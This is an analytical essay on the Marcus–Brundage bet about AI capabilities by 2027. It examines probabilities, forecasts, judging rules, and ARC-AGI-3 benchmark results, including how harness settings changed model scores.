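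Alexander's general complaint is fair, but in his example Marcus would win only if AI failed one more task. A discovery in 2026 would count as the prize-level success, so Brundage could win without the book and the screenplay if AI managed all of Tasks 1 to 6 and the proofs. On the illustrative figures, the chance that AI would fail at least one of those seven is 34 percent, so Alexander's concern was reasonable.

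### Tasks that succeed or fail together

The calculations so far assume that the outcomes of the tasks are independent, which is clearly false. One very capable model could succeed at many tasks at once. A persistent reliability problem, or judges who read the terms strictly, could make it fail several at once. This correlation leaves the expected number of successes at 7.7 but makes very high and very low scores more likely.

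Whether this helps Brundage depends on which tasks are correlated. The next table keeps the same invented probabilities and changes only the correlations. When tasks "move together" in the table, success at a harder one always means success at the easier ones.

| Assumption | Chance of at least eight successes |
|---|---|
| All ten tasks are independent | 58% |
| Only Tasks 1 to 6 move together | 67% |
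| Only Tasks 7 to 9 move together | 39% |
| All ten tasks move together | 40% |

Correlation among Tasks 1 to 6 helps Brundage because he needs nearly all of them. If all six succeed or fail together, his chance of getting them all is 95 percent instead of 74 percent. But among the prize-level tasks, correlation hurts him because he probably needs only one, and independent tasks would give him three separate chances at it. If AI can write a great screenplay only when it can also write a great book, the screenplay task doesn't improve his chance of getting at least one.

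Success with books and success with screenplays are probably closely linked, since both depend on sustained storytelling and the judges' taste. Scientific discovery looks more independent, because a system might excel at chemistry but write dull novels. The truth is therefore probably somewhere between the rows of the table. But the 55 percent chance that Brundage needed on each prize-level task assumed that the three attempts were independent. If they were perfectly correlated, the easiest would need a 91 percent chance by itself.

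For someone much more pessimistic about AI, correlation instead raises the chance of eight or more successes. That chance would be about 5 percent if each of the ten tasks were an independent coin flip, but 50 percent if one flip decided them all. A sceptic who multiplies small probabilities together may therefore underestimate the chance, since a single breakthrough could make most of the tasks achievable.

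### The forecasts

Forecasters have mostly sided with Marcus. A copy of the Metaculus question page from 6 January 2025 gives him an 83 percent chance of winning and Brundage 17 percent, based on 54 forecasters. On 14 November 2025, Marcus was at 85.5 percent on *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*, a Metaculus page of questions based on his predictions. By 17 November, 76 people had forecast, and Marcus was at 85 percent and Brundage at 15, according to the list of similar questions beside an older Metaculus question, romeodean's *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?* (2024).

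The forecast hardly moved in ten months. Better models improved Brundage's chances over that period, but he also had less time left, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. All three figures predate the models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what a well-informed forecaster would think now.

If Brundage had about a 15 percent chance of winning, his expected loss was about $16,700, and a fair stake against Marcus's $2,000 would have been roughly $350. Even if his true confidence was well below 91 percent, he disagreed strongly with the average forecaster on Metaculus.

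It is harder to tell what they disagreed about. A forecaster who was sure that AI would do all seven of the other tasks, but gave each prize-level task about 5 percent, would arrive at 15 percent overall. So would one who gave every task on the list 59 percent. The first forecaster is nearly as optimistic as Brundage except on the prize-level tasks, while the second also doubts that AI will be able to follow a film. Metaculus users seem to have been closer to the first view, since they gave high forecasts for the novel and proof tasks on Marcus's 2022 list, although those questions allowed two more years than the bet.

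The Manifold market requires more caution because its prices from the first days may reflect somewhat different terms. It was already open the day after Marcus and Brundage published their terms, when Marginal Revolution's *Tuesday assorted links* (2024), a post on an economics blog, linked to both the bet and the "Manifold odds". A reply under the Substack post noted that the market still used earlier terms, and someone answered, "I'm updating it!" A chart that spans the change would therefore combine forecasts of two different bets.

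Manifold users also traded on how many tasks AI would do in 2025 alone. On 13 September 2025, with less than four months left, they gave a 28 percent chance that any AI would solve more than four of the ten that year, in a question listed as related to Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. That price may partly have reflected an expectation of generous grading, because whoever settled the market would have had to decide what "solve" meant.

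### How the prediction for 2025 turned out

That question came from Marcus's prediction that no single system would get past four tasks in 2025. Before the year was over, he reviewed his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 and counted sixteen as correct, including this one. *6-7 AI Predictions from subject matter expert Gary Marcus* (2025), a post on a legal technology blog, was pointing readers to his review by 22 December.

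Taylor, an independent grader, also marked the prediction "Correct" in *2025 in AI predictions*, adding that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but not any four of the ten. Marcus would have been right even if AI had passed four.

Neither grader scored the tasks one by one, and Marcus's wording is compatible with anything from zero to four successes. Much of that range probably comes from the difference between a strict and a lenient reading of the tasks. For example, a system that usually answers questions about a new novel correctly passes or fails Task 2 depending on what "reliably" means. The two graders' agreement is good evidence that AI was well short of five successes in December 2025, but much weaker evidence about which tasks were close.

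The end-of-2025 round is also weak evidence of who will win the bet. Brundage had not predicted five successes by then, and he could lose that round completely without being wrong about 2027. A low score after one year is compatible with a forecast of rapid progress, but the score would then have to rise quickly.

Taylor's wider review gives some reason to discount confident optimism. Most of the predictions about 2025 that she evaluated had overestimated progress in AI, though she warned of a selection effect, because people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. Brundage, for example, had written that AI capabilities dangerous enough to cause billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths seemed likely to arrive in 2025, and Taylor graded this "Likely false". She also marked down one of her own predictions for underestimating LLMs.

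Marcus has become more explicit about the outcome he expects. In the same December 2025 post, he predicted that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2027. That comes close to predicting that he will win the bet, given what he and Brundage agreed eight successes would show. He doubted that many people would publicly disagree with the AGI forecast. But he expected his new predictions to be less accurate than the last set, for what he called "a happy reason": researchers had become more open to ideas other than LLMs, which made progress harder to foresee.

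Taylor quotes a forecast Brundage made in 2025. "Very roughly", he expected something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027, with very big developments before then. That is close to the view that led him to make the bet, but the forecast is easier to satisfy than the bet's terms. An AI system could be superhuman at law, programming, mathematics and many other things and still write no book, screenplay or scientific paper that deserves a prize. Brundage's forecast would then be right, but he would lose the bet and Marcus would choose where the $22,000 goes.

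## The rules for judging and what they leave open

Brundage's chances also depend on a panel of judges that he and Marcus do not seem to have chosen yet. The terms give the judges so much freedom that two sensible panels could look at the same AI systems and pick different winners.

### What the judges have to do

Marcus and Brundage have to agree on the judges, so each can veto anyone the other suggests. They haven't settled how many judges there will be, whether a majority is enough, or what happens if they can't agree on a panel. On 27 June 2026, almost eighteen months after they published the post setting out the bet, it still listed no judges. One of the two, apparently Marcus, said in the comments that he isn't a judge.

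Waiting makes it harder to agree on a judge. Neither man yet knows which tasks will be close calls in December 2027. Once they know, each will have a reason to reject a judge who is strict, or lenient, about those tasks. There is already some disagreement about easy cases. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote in passing in September that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero", but Taylor had thought nine months earlier that AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

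Once appointed, the judges may consult anyone they wish and take as long as they need, "perhaps months". They must decide which tasks AI could perform by the end of 2027, and they may rule on how general the successful systems are.

If the judges deliberate until the middle of 2028, developers will probably have newer models by then and may have withdrawn or altered the ones from 2027. Testing whatever is on sale at that point would not show what AI could do by the end of 2027. The judges need a list of eligible systems, and a promise of continued access to them, before the deadline.

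### Feasible, even if nobody has built it

AI can get credit for a task that no existing system performs, as long as the task is technically feasible by the end of 2027 at a modest cost. Marcus and Brundage give $1 million of compute and 10 person-weeks of effort as an example. They didn't want AI to fail a task merely because nobody had tried it, perhaps because there was no money in it. Companies might neglect a program that knows when to laugh at a film, for example.

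Suppose that in December 2027 no product can learn to play an unfamiliar video game, but a general model can read a screen, operate the controls and keep notes. The judges would count Task 4 if a small team could combine these abilities in about ten person-weeks and run the result for less than $1 million, but not if the team would first have to spend a year training a new model.

The cost ceiling must refer to adapting and running an existing model, since training a leading one from scratch costs far more than $1 million. "Per-task" could mean each of the ten tasks, so that $1 million would pay for everything needed to show that AI can write legal briefs. It could also mean each piece of work, which would allow $1 million for a single brief, an amount most clients would not consider modest. Marcus and Brundage also introduced both figures with the word "say", so a judge needn't treat them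 as limits.

Other bettors have set more precise terms. Taylor's collection of predictions includes a bet between Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, and Litt, the mathematician who questioned Task 10. Besiroglu bet that within five years AI would produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals*, a leading mathematics journal, for at most $100,000 of inference (running a model after its training) per paper. The terms make clear both what the money pays for and how much work it has to produce.

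The ten person-weeks are also hard to reconcile with Tasks 7 to 9, which allow little or no human involvement. The natural solution is to let people spend those weeks preparing the system, but bar them from intervening once it starts on the book, screenplay or research.

Judging a system that doesn't exist takes guesswork. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* has a similar rule. If nobody had done this in time, and no negative result had appeared in the last quarter of 2025, the market would settle at its creator's probability that one engineer could have done it in four months with existing AI. The judges of the bet could reasonably follow this rule in considering real attempts first, because a competent team's failure within the cost ceiling is better evidence than an argument that someone else might have succeeded.

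The judges can't adopt the rest, because a prediction market can settle at 60 percent but a task in the bet either counts or doesn't. Suppose they reject two tasks and think each of the other eight has a 60 percent chance of being feasible. If they accept every task that is more likely than not to be feasible, Brundage wins, even though the chance that all eight are feasible is less than 2 percent if they are independent. Marcus and Brundage set no standard of proof, and the judges should require much more than 60 percent confidence to accept a task that nobody has demonstrated.

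In practice, the judges will have to rely heavily on what other people have already built and tested. They could in principle pay someone to test whether AI can do each task, but spending the full allowance on all ten would take $10 million of compute and about two years of one person's work, while the bet decides who directs $22,000 of donations.

### What counts as one system

Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring because people need preparation too. Nobody expects a person to write an Oscar-level screenplay without ever having seen a film. The tailoring must be cheap enough that the result isn't a system built for a single task. The cost ceiling is therefore also a test of generality, though a rough one, since some narrow programs are cheap to build.

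Taken literally, the terms exclude only "10 completely separate systems", and Brundage needs just eight successes. Eight unrelated programs would satisfy that wording but defeat its purpose, because the successes are supposed to be evidence of *general* intelligence. A judge could instead ask what the systems have in common. Using the same trained model throughout and changing only its instructions and tools would count as tailoring. Successes that required training a new network for each task would seem to be poor evidence of general intelligence.

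A harness makes it harder to judge whether an AI counts as one system. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes forecasting systems that usually combine a leading model with a harness for long research projects. The harness includes advice about when to create subagents, which are additional runs of a model that each handle part of the job. If every subagent uses the same model, most people would call the result one system. But a harness might send legal questions to one company's model and mathematical proofs to another's. The user would see a single product, though the only general part might be the program that forwards the requests.

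Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu dealt with this more explicitly in an earlier bet about AI milestones. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, their mathematics and programming milestones allowed a model or an "ensemble of models". That rule is enough for a benchmark, but in a bet about generality someone still has to decide when an ensemble becomes a collection of specialists.

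A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post suggested that a specialised AI such as AlphaFold might accomplish Task 9. One specialised system among eight successes wouldn't break the rule, but it could provide the prize-level success that decides the bet. The judges would then have to decide whether their power to rule on generality lets them disqualify a success or only record their ruling alongside it, because Marcus and Brundage didn't specify.

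### How many attempts, and how many successes

The reader who worried about flukes and cherry-picking identified the most serious gap in the rules. Suppose a system writes an acceptable legal brief 30 percent of the time. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, so it has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If Brundage may show the judges the best of ten, this system will look almost as good as one that never fails.

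Tasks 2 and 6 include the word "reliably", and a footnote to Task 10 requires success on 20 papers out of 20. The other tasks have no stated success rate. Brundage's side could argue that these tasks do not require reliability, because Marcus would have included the word if he had meant it. That argument is convincing for Nobel-level discoveries, but hardly anyone would say that a lawyer can write briefs if seven in ten are unusable. Marcus seems to recognise two standards, since his predictions for 2025 used both "solve" and "reliably solved".

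Failed attempts matter less when the system can detect them itself. If a proof assistant rejects nine bad translations of a proof and accepts the tenth, the user still gets a correct translation. No such checker exists for novels, and if a human editor reads ten AI manuscripts and submits the best, the editor has supplied part of the skill, which is hard to reconcile with "little or no human involvement". So the judges should let a system write any number of drafts, but judge it on every piece of work it submits as final.

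Scott Alexander's 2022 bet with a commenter called Vitor shows how generous a rule about attempts can be. Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that he bet $100 that AI would be able to draw scenes with several specified details by June 2025. They fixed five prompts, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. The model would make ten images for each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was correct in every detail.

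If the attempts are independent and the prompts equally hard, a model that gets each image right 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of at least one correct image in ten, and so a 77 percent chance of passing three or more prompts. Alexander could easily have won with a model that got most images wrong.

The model that won in 2025 got all five prompts right, each on the first try. Alexander concluded that judges had been right to reject earlier models, which had gotten some details right by coincidence.

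### Unreleased models and familiar material

Developers usually test a model before they release it, as OpenAI was doing with o3 when Marcus and Brundage were agreeing on their terms. The feasibility rule is a good reason to count such models, because a task is feasible if a model in a laboratory can do it in December 2027, whether or not the public can use that model.

The judges still need to see the AI work on tasks they choose. Alexander and Vitor agreed to use the best image model that either of them could access, or that someone with access would help them test. A similar rule would suit this bet, and would also cover models that a company offers only to selected customers. Brundage might lose a task because a company refused to cooperate, but the rule would keep Marcus from losing one because of a company's press release.

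Another problem is that a system's training data may have included something close to the answer. Tasks 1 and 2 require new films and novels, but most of the other descriptions don't mention novelty. A model asked to write a brief for a famous case may have been trained on the winning lawyers' brief, and it could produce a fine obituary of a dead celebrity by paraphrasing an old one. Human professionals study earlier work too, so a judge can't object merely because the training data included related work.

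Barnett and Besiroglu also anticipated this. Under their terms, as quoted on Manifold, a gold medal in the IMO Grand Challenge, a mathematics competition for AI, counted only if it was clear that the questions were not in the training set. This can be hard to establish because outsiders rarely know everything a training set contains. The judges could avoid the problem by using material that didn't exist when the developer finished the model. They would also have to control internet access, because even a film released the day before would have reviews online.

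### Broad discretion or fixed criteria

Marcus and Brundage gave the judges "broad discretion" and said they cared about what was technically feasible. The reply to the reader who asked about ambiguous films was also based on that discretion, and nobody could have listed every such case in December 2024.

One critic unintentionally made a good argument for this approach. He complained that Task 6 was underspecified, because a compiler or the core of an operating system is much harder to write than a copy of Substack, and 10,000 lines of one language can express far more than 10,000 lines of another. But he admitted he couldn't find a way to specify the difficulty without being too specific about the task. Readers of Astral Codex Ten had a similar problem with "bug-free". One suggested reading it charitably as having no catastrophic bugs that make a program essentially non-functional, and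 another replied that even "non-functional" was very fuzzy.

Exact criteria can also give the wrong answer. In Remmelt's bet on an AI market crash, his opponent (a different Marcus) could lose if, for example, Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. They chose such criteria because revenue figures are public and verifiable, but they acknowledged that a crash was hard to define. The opponent thought that if he lost, the cause would probably be something idiosyncratic, such as fraud at one company. Everyone would then agree that he had lost, even though there might have been no crash.

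Discretion in judging makes a bet harder to forecast and easier to dispute. An extreme example in Taylor's collection is a $1,000 bet on whether Litt will say, at the end of 2030, that AI has generated any interesting mathematics research. This is easy to settle, but forecasting it requires predicting Litt's taste as well as AI's progress.

Forecasters were badly wrong about how a judge would rule in Alexander's case. Alexander had declared victory after three months, counting three successes, and readers objected. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge employs people to evaluate AI output, had his team review the images, and they accepted only one success. Metaculus then asked, in *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), whether a model would win to Chen's satisfaction by the end of 2023. The page shows a community forecast of 90 percent, but the answer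 was no. Chen had granted two successes, and one of the failures still lacked a bell on the llama's tail.

The bet between Alexander and Vitor also shows that fixed criteria can still leave decisions to the judge. They had agreed on the prompts, the number of attempts and the pass mark, but in 2025 their official judge, the writer Gwern, had to decide whether a basketball was red. He accepted it because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

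The best arrangement is probably to fix the procedure and leave judgements of quality to the panel. Marcus and Brundage wouldn't have to amend the terms, because judges with broad discretion can adopt and publish a procedure.

### A protocol the judges could adopt

The judges could ask developers and independent teams to nominate systems before the end of 2027. Each team would get the ten person-weeks to adapt its system, and then the judges would record the exact version of the model and harness and allow no more changes. They would choose the material only after that, and could draw new novels, legal disputes or games at random from a large pool so that neither bettor could complain about the selection.

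For each task, they would announce the number of trials and the required success rate in advance. A crash or a refusal would count as a failure. The next table compares a rule that accepts one success in ten tries with one that requires 18 successes in 20, assuming the trials are independent.

| True success rate | Chance of at least 1 success in 10 | Chance of at least 18 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
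| 30% | 97% | almost 0% |
| 70% | over 99% | 4% |
| 80% | over 99% | 21% |
| 90% | over 99% | 68% |
| 95% | over 99% | 92% |

The rule of 18 in 20 rejects nearly every system that succeeds 70 percent of the time and seldom rejects one that succeeds 95 percent of the time. Reliably telling 80 percent from 90 percent would take many more trials. The trials should also differ from one another. Twenty briefs on similar contract disputes could all succeed or fail for the same reason, so they would be much weaker evidence than twenty independent tests.

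The judges should check how well people do before accepting 90 percent as the right standard. They could give competent humans the same material and include the humans' work among the trials. If experienced lawyers produced an acceptable brief only 85 percent of the time, a lenient judge would have no reason to require more from AI, though a strict judge might still do so for tasks that demand reliability. The panel would have to choose which standard to apply before seeing the scores.

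Blinding the judges to who or what produced each piece of work would keep their opinions about AI from affecting the verdict. A reader proposed a version of this for Tasks 7 and 8, in which judges would receive unfamiliar books or screenplays and try to pick out the AI-written ones. AI would pass if the judges grouped even one of its texts with the award-winning human works. That pass mark is too low, because judges who correctly identify each AI text 80 percent of the time would still have a 67 percent chance of misplacing at least one out of five.

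It would also be better to ask whether the works are good than whether an AI wrote them. A reader might recognise an AI system by its style and still admire the book, and a dull book can pass for human work because people write dull books too. The judges could mix AI work with human work of the required standard, have several readers rate all of it, and see whether the AI work scored as well.

This would be practical for briefs and obituaries, but twenty novels would take each reader weeks. For books, the judges could use fewer works and more readers, but they would learn less about how often the system succeeds. They can't test scientific discoveries this way, because specialists would recognise any important result that people had already published.

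## New films, new novels and new video games

It is much easier to test an AI on films, novels and games than on scientific discoveries, because companies release new ones every week and the judges can check most answers against the work itself. One might also expect ordinary adults to manage tasks 1, 2 and 4, so the judges can find people to take the same tests as the AI.

### Task 1: watching a new film

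Marcus and Brundage's Task 1 requires several abilities, and a system could have some of them without the others. It might follow the plot but misjudge which moments are funny, or understand the characters but give away the ending.

A twist changes the meaning of earlier scenes. If the helpful neighbour turns out to be the kidnapper, a system that only lists events in order will still describe him as helpful in the first hour. The system must also recognise that the twist is a spoiler, leave it out of the summary, and explain it to anyone who asks. A vague summary would avoid spoilers without showing any understanding, so a judge should mark the summary and the answers together.

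Knowing when to laugh is harder to measure. The task is to notice a joke, not just explain it after someone points it out, which many systems could do. A judge could record a cinema audience, mark the moments when most people laugh, and ask the system to list the funny moments with their times. Because audiences differ, a fair test would compare the system's accuracy with how closely a second audience's laughter matched the first's.

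The ban on making things up gets harder to meet as a system makes more claims. Suppose it makes 40 claims about a film, in its summary and its answers, and each has a 99 percent chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are true is only 67 percent. At 99.9 percent accuracy per claim, the chance is 96 percent. People misremember films too, so a lenient judge would check how often human viewers make things up before deciding how many false claims to allow.

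Unlike an audience, a model usually receives only a sample of a film's frames. A two-hour film at 24 frames a second has 172,800 frames. A sample of one frame per second contains 7,200, or about 4 percent. The model processes these as tokens, the units into which software divides its input, such as pieces of words or parts of a picture. If each frame takes up 100 tokens, the pictures alone come to 720,000 tokens. Sharper pictures use more tokens, so the developer has to choose between including more frames and showing each one more clearly.

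The model can receive the sound as audio or as a transcript of the dialogue. A transcript is compact and preserves most of the plot, but it loses the music, pauses and tone of voice that comedy often depends on. If the film is still too long, a harness can divide it into scenes and have the model take notes on each, then answer questions from the notes. This works only if the notes include the details that turn out to matter later.

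A comment on Marcus and Brundage's post gives a good example of such a detail. Readers were discussing whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders a woman near the end, which the film does not show. One was sure he does, because he checks the soles of his shoes, presumably for blood, after leaving her house. Nobody mentions this aloud, so a system working from a transcript would miss it. A system that saw one frame per second would probably catch the movement, but it would still have to work out why he was checking his shoes.

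The same reader thought that an AI that missed this clue was certainly not AGI. That seems too harsh, since many human viewers miss it. A judge also couldn't use this film, because people have discussed the scene online for years and a model might repeat what they wrote.

The film has to be new for that reason, but a system could still guess some answers about a new film. Thrillers have similar plots, and a model that has learned from thousands of plot summaries may guess correctly that the kindly mentor is the villain. The judges should therefore ask the system every question before it sees the film, giving it only the title and the poster. If it gets a question right at that stage, a correct answer after the film is poor evidence that it understood what it saw.

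Another reader suggested asking about a film that doesn't exist, because honest people admit when they don't know something and chatbots tend to make things up. In an exchange posted in the comments, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't find any information about the invented film *Infinite Garanimals*. It produced a plot only after the user asked it to imagine one. This test of one kind of honesty is easy to run, but a model can pass it without watching anything. A better test would ask about a plausible scene that isn't in the film the system has just seen.

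A full trial might use ten films in their first week of release and give the AI no internet access. People who had seen each film would write the questions, and ordinary viewers would answer them after one viewing. Neither Marcus nor Taylor reported such a trial when they publicly scored the bet, so their verdicts on Task 1 are informed opinions.

On a strict reading, a judge shouldn't count Task 1 as completed without such a trial. The system would have to be right about nearly everything, and it could fail by not laughing in the right places. On a lenient reading, the task looks feasible because ordinary viewers also lose track of minor characters and get scenes wrong. Even if the standard is that low, someone would still have to show that a system meets it.

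### Task 2: reading a new novel

Novels avoid most of the technical problems because they are entirely text. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens. A model's context window limits how much it can take into account at one time, and since 2024 some models have had windows of a million tokens, enough to hold about seven such novels.

A model may still use a long text less well than a short one. In July 2026, in an article about video games (discussed below), OpenAI acknowledged that a fuller context window can slightly impair a model's performance. The alternative is to split the book into chapters and have the model search or summarise them. Searching works well for questions such as who inherited the house, but it's less useful for explaining why a daughter stopped writing to her father if the reasons are spread over twenty chapters and nobody states them.

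Task 2 emphasises questions of the second kind, but only where the answer would be clear to ordinary people. The judges therefore cannot ask for an inference that only a literary critic would draw.

A reader of the bet proposed an "Agatha Christie test", adapted from a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The AI would read a new murder mystery and identify the murderer and the method. If it had to answer before the last chapter, it could not copy the solution from the text, and the judges could check its answer against the author's ending. However, mystery writers try to make most readers guess wrong. A system that failed might still understand novels as well as an ordinary adult, so the judges should treat the test as a bonus, not a requirement. It would be fairer to let the system finish the book and then ask it which earlier details pointed to the murderer.

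To test basic comprehension, the judges could use pairs of statements that differ in one important detail, such as "Anna sold the farm to pay her brother's debts" and "Anna sold the farm to get away from her brother". The system would earn a point only if it accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. Random guessing would earn the point a quarter of the time, and a system that accepted every statement would score zero. The judges would then add open questions about motives, because producing a correct explanation is harder than recognising one.

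The system must do all this "reliably," and a great deal depends on how a judge measures that. A system that answers 95 percent of questions correctly may seem reliable, but it has only about a 36 percent chance of answering all 20 questions about a book correctly. Few human readers would get perfect scores either, so it makes more sense to compare the system's share of correct answers with that of people who have just read the same novel.

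Metaculus forecasters were almost certain that AI would manage the older version of this task before 2030, and Taylor thought AI might already be able to manage the current version, but these were judgements rather than test results.

Task 2 probably has the best chance of the three. A novel fits in the context window, new novels come out every week, and the task requires nothing as elusive as a sense of timing. On a lenient reading of the task, I would expect a system to succeed if the judges ran the trial. On a strict reading the outcome remains open, because a system could be right about nearly every plot point and still miss too many questions about what the author left unsaid.

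### Task 4: what "almost any new video game" demands

A system can pass Task 4 without finishing a game, because it only has to learn and master the basics and then solve original puzzles in the game's world. The task is difficult because the system must be able to do this in "almost any" new game, and a typical month's releases include card games, puzzle games, shooters, racing games and long adventures. A system that can only play games that wait for the player's next move could not play many of them.

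Speed is a serious problem for current models. A model that takes ten seconds to choose each move can make 1,080 moves in three hours, which may be enough to learn a card game. But in an action game that runs at 60 frames a second, 600 frames pass during each decision, and the model's character will probably die. A harness could pause the game after every frame, but then the system would not be playing the same game as people.

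The judges could test this by choosing twenty games at random from those released after the system's developers had finished it. The system and a group of ordinary adults who had never played the games would each get three hours per game. Beforehand, the judges would define the basics of each game, such as completing the opening area or winning a first match. To test the system on original puzzles, they could pay designers to build new levels, so that no walkthrough would contain the answers.

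The trial would be expensive. Ten people playing each of twenty games for three hours would take 600 hours. Players of ARC-AGI-3, a test described below, received $115 for 90 minutes, and at that rate the players alone would cost $46,000. The judges are therefore likely to rely on existing tests, and ARC-AGI-3 is one of the most relevant.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026 to measure how efficiently AI systems learn something new. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design.

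The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy introduction. The later levels combine what the player has learned so far, which makes them a fairly good match for the "original puzzles" in Task 4.

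The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. They allowed only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things can be inside other things, and that some objects pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Every level after the introductory one had to remain unbeaten in automated tests of up to a million random moves.

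Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses another 55, which are semi-private, to test companies' models over the internet, and the last 55 are for its own competition. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics. The foundation never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard, because developers can study those games. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100 percent on all the public games by replaying human moves.

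The foundation also says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, which doesn't mean that an ordinary person would solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers could accept it if at least two of them completed every level. For many games, six or more did.

### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed, h, by the number the AI needed, a, and squares the result:

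level score = (h ÷ a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. An AI that takes fewer actions than the human gets a small bonus, up to a limit. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes five fifteenths.

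Suppose the human needs ten actions on every level, and an AI finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its scores on those levels are 100, 25 and 6.25 percent, but its weighted score for the game is only about 11 percent. An AI can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still get a low ARC-AGI-3 score, and a score of 30 percent does not mean that it solved 30 percent of the games.

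The foundation lowered the human standard soon after launch. In March, the standard was the performance of the second-best of the ten players, according to *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder. The April revision of the paper changed it to a performance near the middle of those who completed the level. People who gave up on a level still don't count, so the standard remains above the average player's performance.

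### From half a percent to 62.7 percent

Under the revised rule, the best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 percent and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.10 percent. At that point, the benchmark was strong evidence that AI couldn't do Task 4.

It stopped being strong evidence within six months. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 30.16 percent and completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had little time for testing and ran the model only at its "High" reasoning effort setting, so it isn't clear whether the model could do better.

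If training on similar games explains much of the jump, the scores are weaker evidence about "almost any" video game. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not explained the jump, and considered specially prepared data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) plausible factors. A company could generate thousands of games in the same style and train a model on them, so that the private games would be new to the model but of a familiar type. Something like this seems to have happened with the foundation's earlier puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the correct code for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code or the benchmark's name.

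The next jump came in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | Not tested |
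| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The first column of scores is the best measure of progress because every model faced much the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many people had instead compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, as TNW had in its earlier coverage. That comparison credits the new model alone for an improvement that came partly from the harness.

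### Why the two harnesses give different scores

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained most of the difference in July. OpenAI's models reason privately before making a move. The foundation's harness discarded that reasoning after each action, leaving the model with a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The model had to work out the game again at every turn, and in a long game it gradually lost the evidence it needed.

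OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and turned on compaction, which replaces an overlong history with a summary. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. There was reason to be cautious about this result, because OpenAI was testing its own model, on the easier games, after a competitor had taken the record. But ARC Prize then ran Astra on the semi-private games with similar features and found an even larger difference.

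Reasoning effort made little difference once Astra had its memory. In the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 96.7 percent with effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

For Task 4, I think a judge should give more weight to the 99.9 percent. The bet is about what AI systems can do at a modest cost, and its terms don't require a model to work without its usual memory. OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming assistant, and neither feature contains advice about how to play games. Human players also keep their memories between moves. The run cost about $342 per game, which is much more than the roughly $13 each human player earned per game before bonuses, but far less than the bet's example of $1 million.

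Other harnesses deserve more suspicion. In early testing, the foundation gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness that researchers had developed while studying a few of the public games. The harness raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0.0 to 97.1 percent, but on another game the model scored 0.0 percent with or without it. The people who built the harness had probably supplied much of the insight behind the higher score, so a judge should not credit the AI with learning that game.

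The Standard score is still useful. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where the model must decide for itself which notes to keep. The score also allows a fair comparison between companies. Chollet told The Decoder that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he thought this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and costs. In March, the foundation had planned to keep harness results off its official leaderboard, but it now reports both scores.

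### How well Astra played

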